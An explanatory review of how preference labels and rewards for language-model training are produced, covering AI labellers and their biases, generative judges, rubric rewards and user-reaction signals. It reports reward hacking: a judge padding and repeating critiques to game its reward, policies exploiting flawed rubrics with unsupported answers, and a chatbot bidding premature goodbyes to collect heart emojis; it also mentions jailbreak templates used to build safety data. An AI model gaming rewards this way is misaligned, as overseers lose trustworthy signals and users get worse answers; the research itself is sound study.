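On mathematics and multiple choice, GPT-3.5 tended to favour the more detailed and better-presented answer, and a policy trained on its labels learned to write such answers. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, but the share of answers that met their basic requirements fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. In one case, a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The original model gave the line, while the trained one recited a long passage and added an inaccurate commentary. The evaluation had only 240 prompts, so the fall amounts to 11 answers. The benchmark results are more convincing, as the policy's average on four standard tests of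 knowledge, coding and mathematics had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Li and colleagues improved the labels by giving GPT-3.5 the known answer to each mathematics and multiple-choice question. GPT-3.5 first sorted the responses into right and wrong, then compared the reasoning in the right ones. Pairs of wrong responses received no label. With this change, the benchmark average held at 47.3 after the same number of steps, and the share of satisfactory responses rose to 65.0%. However, the method needs known answers, which developers can often use as a verifiable reward.

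Later models judge such pairs much better than GPT-3.5. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the better answer 59.8% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so 86.2% of the time at its highest setting, but only 67.5% of the time on the knowledge questions. Extra reasoning can uncover a mistake in a calculation more easily than it can supply a fact the model never learned.

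A model's accuracy in judging harm also depends on the answers it judges. In Tencent's checks, GPT-4 correctly judged whether an answer was harmful about 88% of the time. But *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which model judges performed close to chance on the answers where safety labels matter most, those produced by red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to expose its faults).

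Two comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to model labels, at least under some conditions. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge on its own verdicts. The judge gave eight verdicts on each pair, and the method combined the majority verdict with labels from earlier rounds to decide what to reward. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on labelled data. The approach relies on the starting model being right more often than wrong, because training on a mistaken majority would reinforce the mistake.

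*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes using a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to produce labels. Four people compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on 50,000 of the original labels in Anthropic's dataset. The probe's labels gave better results with IPO, a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but worse results with DPO, which is more sensitive to label noise.

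### Biases of model raters

Position bias is the simplest bias to measure, because the rater can judge every pair in both orders. Lee and colleagues counted how often PaLM 2 picked the same position after they swapped the two answers, thereby reversing its preference. The large model did so on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always picked the answer shown first, while the two smaller models nearly always picked the one shown second.

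Averaging a labeller's ratings over both orders of a pair of answers stops position bias from favouring either answer, but it can't show which one is better if the labeller only responded to the order. If a labeller always gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, the average for every pair is 50%. The reward model then learns to score the two answers equally, even when one is clearly better. JudgeBench results can be scored more strictly, by counting a verdict only if it is correct in both orders.

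To measure length bias, a developer can have people and the model judge the same pairs and compare how often each chooses the longer answer. The developer can also fit a curve that predicts the verdict from the ratio of the answers' lengths, then use its prediction for answers of equal length. When Lee and colleagues applied this method to their human evaluators' verdicts, RLAIF's win rate on summaries fell from 71% to 59%. People like longer answers too, so a model that prefers them may be reproducing human taste. Comparing the model with people shows only whether its preference is stronger. Instructions to ignore length may help, and for questions with known answers, checking correctness first removes much of the opportunity for the bias.

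Model judges may also favour answers from their own family of models, which researchers call self-enhancement bias. Measuring it requires a human reference, since the family's answers may really be better. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and people judge the same 266 pairs, in which the paper's own model competed with older OpenAI models. The paper's model had an average win rate of 64.3% with people, 67.3% with GPT-4 and 76.1% with Claude. GPT-4 was therefore closer to people than Claude was, and rated OpenAI's competitor slightly higher than people did. Without the human figure, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude could look like GPT-4's bias towards OpenAI's models.

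Taking votes from models in several different families reduces the influence of any one family's style. It does less to reduce the influence of preferences that the models share, and they are likely to share some if they were trained on similar text or on one another's answers.

### Many model labels and a few human ones

UltraFeedback was an early attempt to make model ratings careful enough for general use. Cui and colleagues gathered about 64,000 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. The pool included models of different sizes from the same families, so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written standard for each score, saw all four answers together and explained its ratings. These ratings produced about 340,000 preference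 pairs.

People agreed with GPT-4 on 59.7% of a sample of 400 pairs, and with one another on roughly 55–58%. Ties counted as a third option, so chance agreement was 33%. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices with 66.8% average accuracy on four public datasets. Adding human preference data raised this to 71.0%, but that data came from the same sources as three of the four datasets, and the gain on the fourth was 0.1 points. The human labels had mainly taught the reward model the habits of particular groups of labellers.

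Skywork-Reward-V2 uses people to direct the model raters. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, many with unreliable labels, and kept 26 million. They built up the first million over eight rounds:

1. People carefully label a small set of pairs, which serves as a test.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the program finds the human-labelled pairs it gets wrong or is unsure about.
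3. For each of these, the program retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. A pair that the reward model gets right with 80% confidence brings in two, and one that it gets wrong brings in eight.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the program combines their votes.

The examples made the language models' labels more useful, perhaps because the program chose examples similar to the pair being labelled. After the eight rounds, the remaining millions of pairs needed no human labelling. The program kept pairs whose existing labels agreed with the trained reward models and sent doubtful ones to the language models. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

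In a separate test on one round, filtering by language models without human guidance raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A further test varied the help labellers had. Their work raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines, code execution and chatbots. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for unrelated reasons, so unaided labellers had no clear advantage over the models. Most of the benefit came from people who used tools and made the final judgement themselves.

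Other methods decide which pairs people should label. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both human and model labels for 10,000 pairs. They trained a program to predict how well a reward model would perform with any given mixture of the two, then picked the mixture with the best prediction. It outperformed either source alone, and the approach also worked on three other datasets. They found that the pairs that gained from human labels were not simply the hardest, but included prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) tests, among other methods, a cheaper alternative in which a language model checks existing labels and deletes or reverses those it marks as wrong.

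A small sample of human labels can also correct the model's labels statistically. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that mixing the two kinds of label doesn't remove a bias. Suppose a model picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, while people pick it in 55% of 500 similar pairs. Pooling all the labels gives 69%, almost the same as the model alone. If the model also labels the 500 human pairs and picks the longer answer in 70% of them, its measured bias is 15 points. Subtracting this from the large sample's 70% gives 55%.

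Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = loss on many model labels − (loss on the human sample with model labels − loss on the human sample with human labels).

If the human sample contains answers from different models, the method gives more weight to pairs that would be likely to appear in the model-labelled data. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected policies came close to one trained entirely on human labels. However, the correction is itself uncertain. In the example, if people and the model disagreed on a quarter of the 500 pairs, the estimated bias would have a standard error of about two points. The method also assumes that human labels are correct, so it would preserve labellers' preference for a confident tone.

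### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries with GPT-4, in both orders and with written reasoning, cost about $0.06 at 2023 prices, and that human labelling cost more than ten times as much. Li and colleagues reported a much larger difference. GPT-3.5 compared nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, or ¥0.35 with the correctness checks. Three human labellers cost ¥6.3 per pair, or about ¥227 for all 36 pairs of answers, although the paper gives about ¥150. On either figure, the human labels cost several hundred times as much.

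Comparing labels by price can be misleading when they differ in accuracy. If errors were random, a developer would learn as much from one label with an 80% chance of being right as from roughly 25 with a 56% chance. Li and colleagues' correctness checks therefore bought a large improvement for ¥0.03 a prompt. Buying more labels would not have fixed GPT-3.5's errors in mathematics, because it consistently favoured the more detailed answer.

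### What still depends on people

Someone has to decide what the labelling model should look for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing the principles in Constitutional AI is itself a human judgement about how the model should behave. Anthropic's researchers chose their 16 principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and said that a larger group should redevelop them. Two later variants are Collective Constitutional AI, which draws principles from members of the public, and Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to extract them from existing human labels. Written principles are easier to inspect and argue about than 100,000 separate choices, but the labelling model still has to interpret each word of a phrase like "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" in a particular case.

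People also supply the validation sets, the labelled pairs that developers hold back for checking. Li and colleagues needed these to discover that GPT-3.5 was worse than chance on multiple-choice questions, a problem that was not visible in its overall agreement of 59%. A validation set needs enough pairs of each type to reveal such differences, and experts have to label the specialist ones. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgements of trained human experts as the standard.

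Disputed cases are harder to delegate to a model because people often disagree due to differing views rather than mistakes, as the abstract of a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, also notes. If a labelling model gives an answer 60%, that may reflect uncertainty about which answer is better or a real division among people. A developer has to ask the people concerned to find out which, and then decide whose view the model should follow.

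## Do reward models that write out a judgement work better than ones that only give a score?

Large generative reward models can judge answers slightly more accurately than single-score models. Small ones do worse, and generative models of any size take more computation to run. Their written judgements also give developers more to train on than a verdict alone. For example, a developer can compare the judge's reasons with human reasons, or replace the overall verdict with a checklist.

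### Training a judge to match human labels

The developer starts with a language model that can already reason at length and gives it the two answers from a labelled preference pair. The model discusses their strengths and weaknesses, then chooses between them, and a program checks the choice against the human label. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the label serves the same purpose as the known answer to a mathematics problem.

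GRPO then adjusts the judge. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the panicking presenter pair, and six of them pick the warm answer, as the rater did. The average reward is 0.75, so each matching attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each of the other two has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in the six matching attempts more likely and the reasoning in the other two less likely. Nobody has to write sample reasoning for the judge to imitate, but the reward depends only on which answer the judge picks, so its reasoning goes unchecked.

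### Nvidia's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano

Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a complete version of this method. The policy has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. Nvidia built the much larger judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters that uses 22 billion for each token.

The judge's training data came from HelpSteer3, votes on LMArena (a public site where people compare chatbots' answers), and synthetic safety pairs. For harmful prompts, each pair set a safe answer against a harmful one. Nvidia obtained the harmful answers with jailbreak templates, or by prompting models directly and picking out harmful answers with a classifier. For harmless prompts, each pair set a normal answer against a needless refusal. A judge trained only on the harmful prompts could have learned to favour refusals even for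 harmless ones.

For each pair, the judge gives both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward is

−10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − error in first score − error in second score − error in ranking.

If the human labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. A perfect judgement earns 0. Unlike the match-or-miss reward, this one penalises large errors more than small ones. Nvidia also trained on every pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

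The trained judge's scores were then used to reward the policy, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. Each answer therefore appeared in two comparisons, once as the first answer and once as the second, and its basic reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

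If the two helpfulness scores in a comparison are equal, the program uses the ranking to break the tie. It adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. For example, two answers that both score 4, with a ranking of 2, end up with 5.5 and 2.5. This can exaggerate small differences, because a tied pair may finish three points apart while a pair scored 4 and 3 stays one point apart.

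During training, the policy's output quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning it wrote before answering, which wasn't part of the judge's input, so the judge's bias toward long answers can't have been the main cause. Nvidia added a correction that compares lengths only among answers to the same prompt. The shortest reasoning gets a 1, the longest gets a 0, and the others fall in between. The program subtracts the group's average from each value and adds half the result to the reward. If the average is 0.6, the shortest gains 0.2 and the longest loses 0.3. The program does the same for the length of the answers.

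The answer with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer in the group can also each earn a bonus of 0.5, but only if their basic reward is in roughly the group's top fifth. Without that condition, the policy could have earned the bonus with brief, poor answers. Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without any loss of accuracy.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused the judge recipe, the data and the length correction for another model built on the same pretrained base, but went back to comparing all 120 pairs to get a better signal. In one test, 100 training steps raised the model's score on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard v2, a chat benchmark, from 71.5 to 81.7, and its creative writing score from 40.6 to 68.6. Sixty more steps raised the creative writing score to 71.2 but lowered the difficult-prompt score to 80.7.

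These results show that a generative judge can train a good chat model, but not that it does so better than a single-score model, because both projects used only the generative judge at this stage. Nvidia chose it because such judges had generalised better to new answers in earlier research.

### How size changes the comparison

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tested both kinds of reward model on the same seven sets of labelled pairs, which included general requests and creative writing. The table gives the average accuracies they reported in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* for specially trained reward models.

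| Parameters | Single-score models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | 66–69% | 58–63% |
| 32 billion | None tested | 70–73% |
| 70 billion | 72% | None tested |

The best single-score model at the smaller size was about five points ahead of the best generative one. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for that generative model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Single-score models improved by only three points from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, while generative models improved by almost ten from 7 billion to 32 billion. A plausible explanation is that a small model's written reasoning often contains mistakes that lead it to the wrong verdict, a problem single-score models avoid because they don't write out their reasoning.

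The comparison wasn't controlled, because the models had different starting points and training data. The single-score models also dated from 2024, so they didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2, the 2025 model that used people to direct its model raters. On other benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter version easily beat an older 70-billion-parameter model. Better data might therefore have raised accuracy as much as written reasoning did. GPT-5, with no special training as a judge, scored 75%, higher than any of the trained reward models. Accuracy on fixed pairs is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model will train a policy.

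### Learning from written human critiques

Random guessing matches the label half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. Wang and colleagues used the short justifications that HelpSteer3's labellers wrote to check how often judges gave the right verdict for bad reasons. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, a user wanted a comforting message for a friend who had lost a job. The judge called "I'm so sorry to hear" sombre and preferred a breezy message, which the labeller had criticised for dismissing the friend's feelings.

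To reward sound reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5 mini extract the main points from the judge's critique and the human critique and measure how well they matched. The judge earned 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its critique also matched the human one well enough. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, this method was right 86% of the time, compared with 49% when GPT-5 mini assessed the critiques directly, without seeing the human ones.

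The judge also learned to exploit this reward. When the measure counted only how many of the human's points appeared in the critique, the judge listed a huge number of complaints. A measure that also penalised unmatched points stopped this at first, but after longer training the judge began repeating the same complaint. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

Few datasets include written critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict the extra reward for pairs that had only a label. They kept updating it as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate. Giving the extra reward to only some pairs did worse than leaving it out.

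With the critique reward, the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The effect on policies was larger. The researchers trained two copies of a small policy, one against this judge and one against a judge trained only on labels. Four language models compared the two policies' answers, and on average the first policy won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

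The judges differed even more at choosing the best of eight programs. Without a judge, the policy's programs passed a coding test 77% of the time. The pass rate rose to 86% when the critique-trained judge chose and fell to 75% when the label-trained judge did.

### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

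reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. One prompt asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric for that prompt, with the weights the researchers assigned to each category.

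| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains this by the polarity of the two solvents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses solubility constants | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains the effect of "immulcifiers" | Important | 0.7 |
| Analyses the chemical properties involved | Important | 0.7 |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 |
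| Adds further examples or detail | Optional | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 5.3. A short, correct answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 2.9 / 5.3, or 0.55. An answer that names the wrong solvent but meets the other six criteria scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A weighted sum can therefore give a thorough but wrong answer a higher score than a short, correct one. The rubric copied the word "immulcifiers" from the original question, where it seems to be a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The question's reference answer was one sentence naming ethanol, so the language model had to supply the other criteria itself.

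Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their most successful version, the judge read the rubric and gave each answer one overall rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. In relative terms, the policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than one trained on the same kind of rating without a rubric. HealthBench uses doctors' rubrics to mark answers in 5,000 medical conversations, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions. A single generic rubric for all prompts did worse than the tailored ones.

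GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned what that model tends to score highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

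| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone gave about two thirds as much improvement as the best rubric. The weights mattered little, since removing the category labels in a related test only raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

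### Credit for unsupported or missing content

A rubric can reward a false answer if the model that wrote it misinterpreted the evidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that require a firm conclusion from documents that don't support one. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, based on documents stating that no prevention trials exist. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet included a criterion that gave full marks for "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that stated 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

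The researchers had 11 language models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Another model read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer, and a checker decided whether the answer made unsupported claims. For 8–26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rate was 36–98%. It was zero for rubrics that followed the researchers' own notes on what the evidence allowed.

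Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation only partly. On the difficult tasks, it fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49% for three models. The exact rates are uncertain, because replacing the checker changed one result from 33% to 76% for identical answers. The test is harsher than training in one respect, since a policy in training doesn't see the rubric, but the policy may still find the same weakness by trying thousands of answers.

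The judge can also misapply a sound rubric. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart stent, and the rubric requires the response to include a question about where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic sentences instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit to 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini to 95.0%. Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic sentences did. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the two models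 look like worse judges than they are.

Wrongly awarding points to an answer can reverse what the policy learns from it. Suppose four answers score 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the last score includes 0.2 for something the answer doesn't contain. The group average is 0.575, so GRPO makes the last answer more likely. Without the error, that answer would score 0.5, below the new average of 0.525, and GRPO would make it less likely. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with these two judges, the reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell.

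### Reference material, better rubric writers and changing criteria

One remedy is to give the judge or the rubric writer information that the policy doesn't have. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, rubrics did better when they drew on a reference answer or on notes about what the evidence allowed. But somebody has to produce that material, and a language model given only a one-sentence reference answer still has to rely on its own judgement for most of the rubric.

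Fan and Yoon prepared multiple-choice questions about facts that a good answer should contain, then had a small model try to answer them after reading only the policy's answer. If the policy had left a fact out, the small model could only guess. For each criterion, their judge also gave separate marks for whether the answer met it, whether the required content was present, and whether the evidence supported it. The credit was the lowest of the three marks, so a confident general remark could no longer make up for missing content.

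Developers can also improve the rubric writer. Fan and Yoon mention several projects that train it together with the policy or the judge. Choosing a stronger model helps too, at least on the impossible tasks, where dishonest answers beat 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. The choice of model mattered less on HealthBench. Policies trained on rubrics that six different models wrote without reference answers scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, compared with 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics with reference answers.

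Changing the criteria during training gives the policy less time to exploit any one of them. Fan and Yoon revised their rubrics between stages, for instance replacing a vague requirement to consider the patient's location with a requirement to ask for it. They accepted a revision only if it improved agreement with a separate set of reference judgements. Compared with training with an unchanging judge, their full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a medical question set, and by about 3 points on the hardest HealthBench prompts. Those gains come from all the method's changes together, so they don't show how much the rubric revisions contributed.

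Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested changing the criteria during training on creative writing. They first trained the small model Qwen3-4B against a fixed rubric. The reward kept rising, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps. When they trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, even though the stories kept getting better on that criterion. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, with the earlier criteria sharing the rest. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the policy's stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward was its weighted share of wins.

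Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 71% of the pairs. This is good evidence that a model can improve its writing using only its own judgements and a list of criteria. The annotators didn't compare the trained model with one trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence for that comparison comes from language models. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 each compared both models' stories with the starting model's. The fixed-rubric model won 52–61% of the time, depending on the judge, and the model trained with added criteria won 59–69%.

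On a second benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the fixed-rubric model's stories over the starting model's 57.5% of the time. Comparing stories in pairs under the same fixed rubric raised this to 69.6%, and also adding the criteria in stages raised it to 73.9%. Most of the gain on fiction came from the paired comparisons. On HealthBench, adding criteria in stages helped more than paired comparisons did. The fixed rubric improved the starting model's score by 8.3%, adding criteria in stages improved it by 13.4%, and doing both stages and paired comparisons improved it by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to mark one answer at a time, because many are about whether the answer contains a particular piece of information.

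### Running costs

The extra compute for written judgements depends on how many judgements each prompt needs and how much the judge writes. The table shows the number of judgements per prompt in several of these designs.

| Design | Answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score model | 16 | 16, with no text to write |
| Generative judge, answers in a ring | 16 | 16 |
| Generative judge, all pairs | 16 | 120 |
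| Rubric with one overall rating | 16 | 16 |
| Rubric with 7 or 8 criteria marked separately | 16 | About 120 |
| All pairs compared on each of 13 criteria | 8 | 364 |

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 500, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per comparison. A single-score model reads 9,600 tokens to score 16 answers. A generative judge using the ring reads 17,600 and writes 16,000, and one that compares all pairs reads 132,000 and writes 120,000. Writing is also slower than reading, because a model processes a whole text at once but produces new tokens one at a time.

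A judge's size can add to the difference in computation. Nvidia's judge uses about seven times as many parameters per token as the policy it trains, so each token it writes takes roughly seven times as much computation. Motwani and colleagues limited the computation by using a judge the same size as the policy. Rubrics can make small judges more practical. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped judges of every size they tested to pick answers that medical practitioners had approved over deliberately worsened versions, and the smallest judge improved most.

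Training the judge also takes extra time. Wang and colleagues' critique reward lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds for their 7-billion-parameter judge and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter one, with some of the work running in parallel. The developer trains the judge only once, but the judge has to run at every step of the policy's training. To reduce that computation without relying on a single ring, Motwani and colleagues suggest a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, in which answers with similar records are compared with each other. The number of comparisons then grows only slightly faster than the number of answers, rather than with its square.

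## How are users' reactions turned into a reward?

Developers log how people respond to a deployed model's answers, then usually train a reward model to predict how people would respond to a new answer. The data costs little to collect and comes from the people who use the product. However, most answers get no reaction, and reactions often depend on something other than the answer's quality. A chatbot that Meta trained to get heart emojis received up to 28% more of them, but it also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

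### What products record

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | Only people with strong feelings press the button |
| Heart or other emoji | The user loved the answer | The user is ending the conversation politely |
| Choice between two answers | The chosen answer is better | The user is testing the models and doesn't need either answer |
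| Follow-up message | A complaint, correction or thanks | The user has moved on to a new request |
| Copied, shared or kept text | The answer was useful | People rarely copy casual chat, even if they enjoy it |
| Continued conversation | The answer was engaging | The answer was incomplete |
| Return visit days later | The user is satisfied | The user has a habit or a deadline |

A choice between two answers produces an ordinary preference pair. The other signals usually concern a single answer, so developers train the reward model to predict the probability of the reaction, using the yes-or-no loss described earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much less accurate this makes the reward model. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad according to whether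 the labeller had chosen it. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. Real reactions are harder to learn from, because users differ in which prompts they react to and why.

Han and colleagues wanted to choose a signal for Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, so they checked which first-day reactions predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days later. When a user's rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Some people may simply enjoy talking to a chatbot,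 which would lead them both to send hearts and to come back.

Another Meta team was more cautious with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained small models to predict five signals, including whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They used only that signal and thumbs-up, and only to help select answers for supervised fine-tuning. Their main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons because they could control the quality of those, while the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

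Some researchers have tried signals that users don't intend to send. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that also takes in mouse movements and gaze, which mattered more than answer length. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) measured features of conversations such as how long each turn took, how often the model repeated itself and how far the topic drifted from the user's goal. They used about 2,100 conversations that crowdworkers had rated for satisfaction. Given two conversations with different ratings, a model that used only these measurements picked the better-rated one 68% of the time. A language model that read the transcripts was right 70% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80% of the time. They didn't train a policy on the signal, so it is unclear whether the measurements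 would stay informative if a policy were optimized for them.

### What no reaction means

Reactions are rare. Users of Meta AI give a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model classify them. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

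The users who react and the occasions when they react are also unrepresentative. Hearts on Meta AI are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. They also read examples in which users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some of this praise was part of a jailbreak, meant to encourage the model to keep going.

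A missing reaction is ambiguous, because a satisfied user may read a useful answer and close the window. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a reaction such as copying as the product of two events:

copied = liked × acted.

Both must equal 1 for the log to show a copy. If the log shows nothing, the user may have disliked the answer, or liked it without acting. The chance of acting also varies with the type of answer, as in this invented example:

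| | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Liked | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that a user copies a liked answer | 50% | 5% |
| Copied | 300 | 30 |
| Not copied | 700 | 970 |
| Liked, among those not copied | 300 (43%) | 570 (59%) |

If the developer counts every uncopied answer as disliked, factual answers appear to have 30% approval and casual replies 3%, even though users liked both equally. Assuming that users liked the same share of uncopied answers of each type doesn't solve the problem, because they liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied casual replies.

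The researchers' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability *y* that the user liked an answer, and the other estimates the probability *t* that the user would act on liking it. For an uncopied answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

*y*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *yt*).

With *y* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.5, this gives the 43% in the table. Training then counts the answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both networks, and repeats the calculation with the new estimates.

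The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels, hiding some of the positive labels to imitate users who don't react. On UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, ImplicitRM explained 52%, and the best existing correction explained 48%. On a safety dataset the figures were 55%, 79% and 75%, in the same order. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer treating silence as dislike, and existing methods achieved much of it.

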